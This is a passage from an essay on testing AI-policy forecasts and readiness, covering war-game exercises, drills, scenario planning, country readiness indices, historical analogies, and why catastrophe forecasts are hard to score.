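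Most of this record is about technology, but a judgement about timing also needs forecasts about institutions. Someone could have been right about the mathematics gold medal and badly wrong about when Congress would pass a law. The indicator table would start to provide a record for institutions, but only after several years.

### Exercises and drills

Institutions can also practise. The Paris simulation, in which the American team's ban on chip exports raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan, had 12 players, including former officials and AI researchers. TIME reports that after an hour they had brought the imagined world to the edge of war. The game was set in 2026, so it can now be compared with the real year, in which Washington relaxed one of its chip bans instead of blocking all exports, and the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The exercise was a poor prediction,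 but it was meant as a rehearsal, and it usefully showed how quickly experienced people can escalate a crisis.

Even an exercise that correctly identifies problems may not lead anyone to fix them. Between January and August 2019, the American health department simulated the spread of a new influenza virus from China in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. A draft report that October described confusion over who was in charge and shortages of medical supplies. When COVID-19 arrived a few months later, the country had both problems. An exercise is therefore a better test of readiness when a second one follows to check whether anybody fixed the faults.

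Drills use the real equipment and staff. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have traditionally sent test messages every hour, including passages from Shakespeare and Chekhov, so they would soon notice a broken line. In January 2018 an employee in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real missile attack and sent a warning to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The state learned more about its warning system from this humiliating failure than it could have from a written plan.

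A drill for AI could require a company to stop a training run on an hour's notice while an official times it. Another could send a harmless message through the US-China channel on a Sunday night. Neither drill would show whether a president would order a halt in a real crisis with a rival close behind.

Policymakers can also test a policy against several imagined futures. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios with two endings each, varying how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. A sensible policy should work tolerably in most of them. In one scenario, progress stalls by late 2026 for lack of data and investment, which is close to the opposite of what happened. That doesn't discredit the exercise, because CFG wrote the scenarios to provoke planning rather than to predict. But it does mean that testing a policy against them doesn't show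 which future is likely.

### Comparing countries and past technologies

One possible test is to compare countries, as researchers did during the pandemic. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics and put the United States first. The United States then had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates of any rich country. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in BMJ Global Health in 2023 that countries with better scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for age and for deaths missing from official counts. So the index was somewhat informative on average but badly wrong about the country it ranked first. An AI readiness index that misjudged the United States as badly would be of little use, because most of the leading AI developers are there.

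Comparing American states won't help much either. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, but the same few companies will have to obey both laws. A company that has already written its report for New York has little reason to keep it from California for another 12 days.

Past technologies offer more cases, but we know how they turned out, so a fairer test would use only what people knew at the time. In 1974, a careful observer had good reason to say that genetic engineering was coming too early, since leading biologists were asking each other to stop. The accidents they feared did not happen. In 1930, the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a CFC and blew out a candle with it to show that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable. A careful observer then would have seen nothing to worry about, but CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer.

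People find it hard to ignore what they know about how history went, so some researchers use AI systems as judges and show them only documents from before the event. But a model may have learned the outcome during training, or the documents may reveal it. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that several papers claim AI matches superforecasters, based on questions whose answers were already known. In live tournaments, where nobody could know the answers, professional forecasters beat AI in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of those leads was small enough to be chance. The problem would be worse in a test on past technologies, because every large model has been trained on text about events such as the bombing of Hiroshima.

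### What testing cannot settle

AI will make the transition to superintelligence once at most, and a single result says little about a probability. Suppose a reader finds two people equally credible, one of whom puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. If the transition goes well, the reader's confidence in the more worried person should fall only to

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.99} \approx 41\%$$

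from 50. A safe arrival would not show that the date was wise, just as a drunk driver who gets home has not shown that he was fit to drive.

A correct forecast of human extinction would never earn points, because nobody would be left to score it. In October 2026, 168 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1 per cent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. That is far below the 28 per cent risk of existential catastrophe on the same website if AGI arrives in the 2030s. Part of the gap comes from the wording, because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors and can take longer than five years. The 1 per cent is also weak evidence of safety, because forecasters who care about points have a reason to enter the lowest number allowed.

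A forecast might also be impossible to score, even after a bad outcome. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak imagines looking back on a failed transition. He guesses that the most likely failure is a "hot mess", in which many smaller harms add up and no single event is to blame. Pessimists would say they had warned of this, optimists would point out that there had been no catastrophe, and the wording of a question written in 2026 might not settle who was right.

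Thresholds can also move. In Wiblin's interview, Ord complains that forecasters use the same words for very different things, most of all "AGI". The Forecasting Research Institute settles its own AGI question by whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, so forecasters are partly predicting how the panel will vote. The institute had to revise an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics found an error involving a question of this kind, in which panellists were predicting what others would say. Companies can also meet a threshold in name only. For example, a developer could admit auditors and then remove most of their evidence before publication, as Anthropic did with METR. Settling the wording in advance and naming a referee who works for neither side would help.

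Forecasts are hardest to test when they warn of a danger and people act to prevent it. Programmers repaired so many computers before 2000 that little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. If warnings about AI frighten Congress into creating a regulator by 2029, the pessimists will lose points on the row about halting a training run, even though their warnings helped to create the regulator. They can avoid this by forecasting what will happen if nobody acts, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes no deliberate slowdown. But then the forecast can't be tested if there is such a slowdown, and a forecaster who was wrong can say that the world changed course. A fairer record would include two forecasts from each person, made on the same day, one assuming that a named law passes and one assuming that it fails, so that at least one can be tested.
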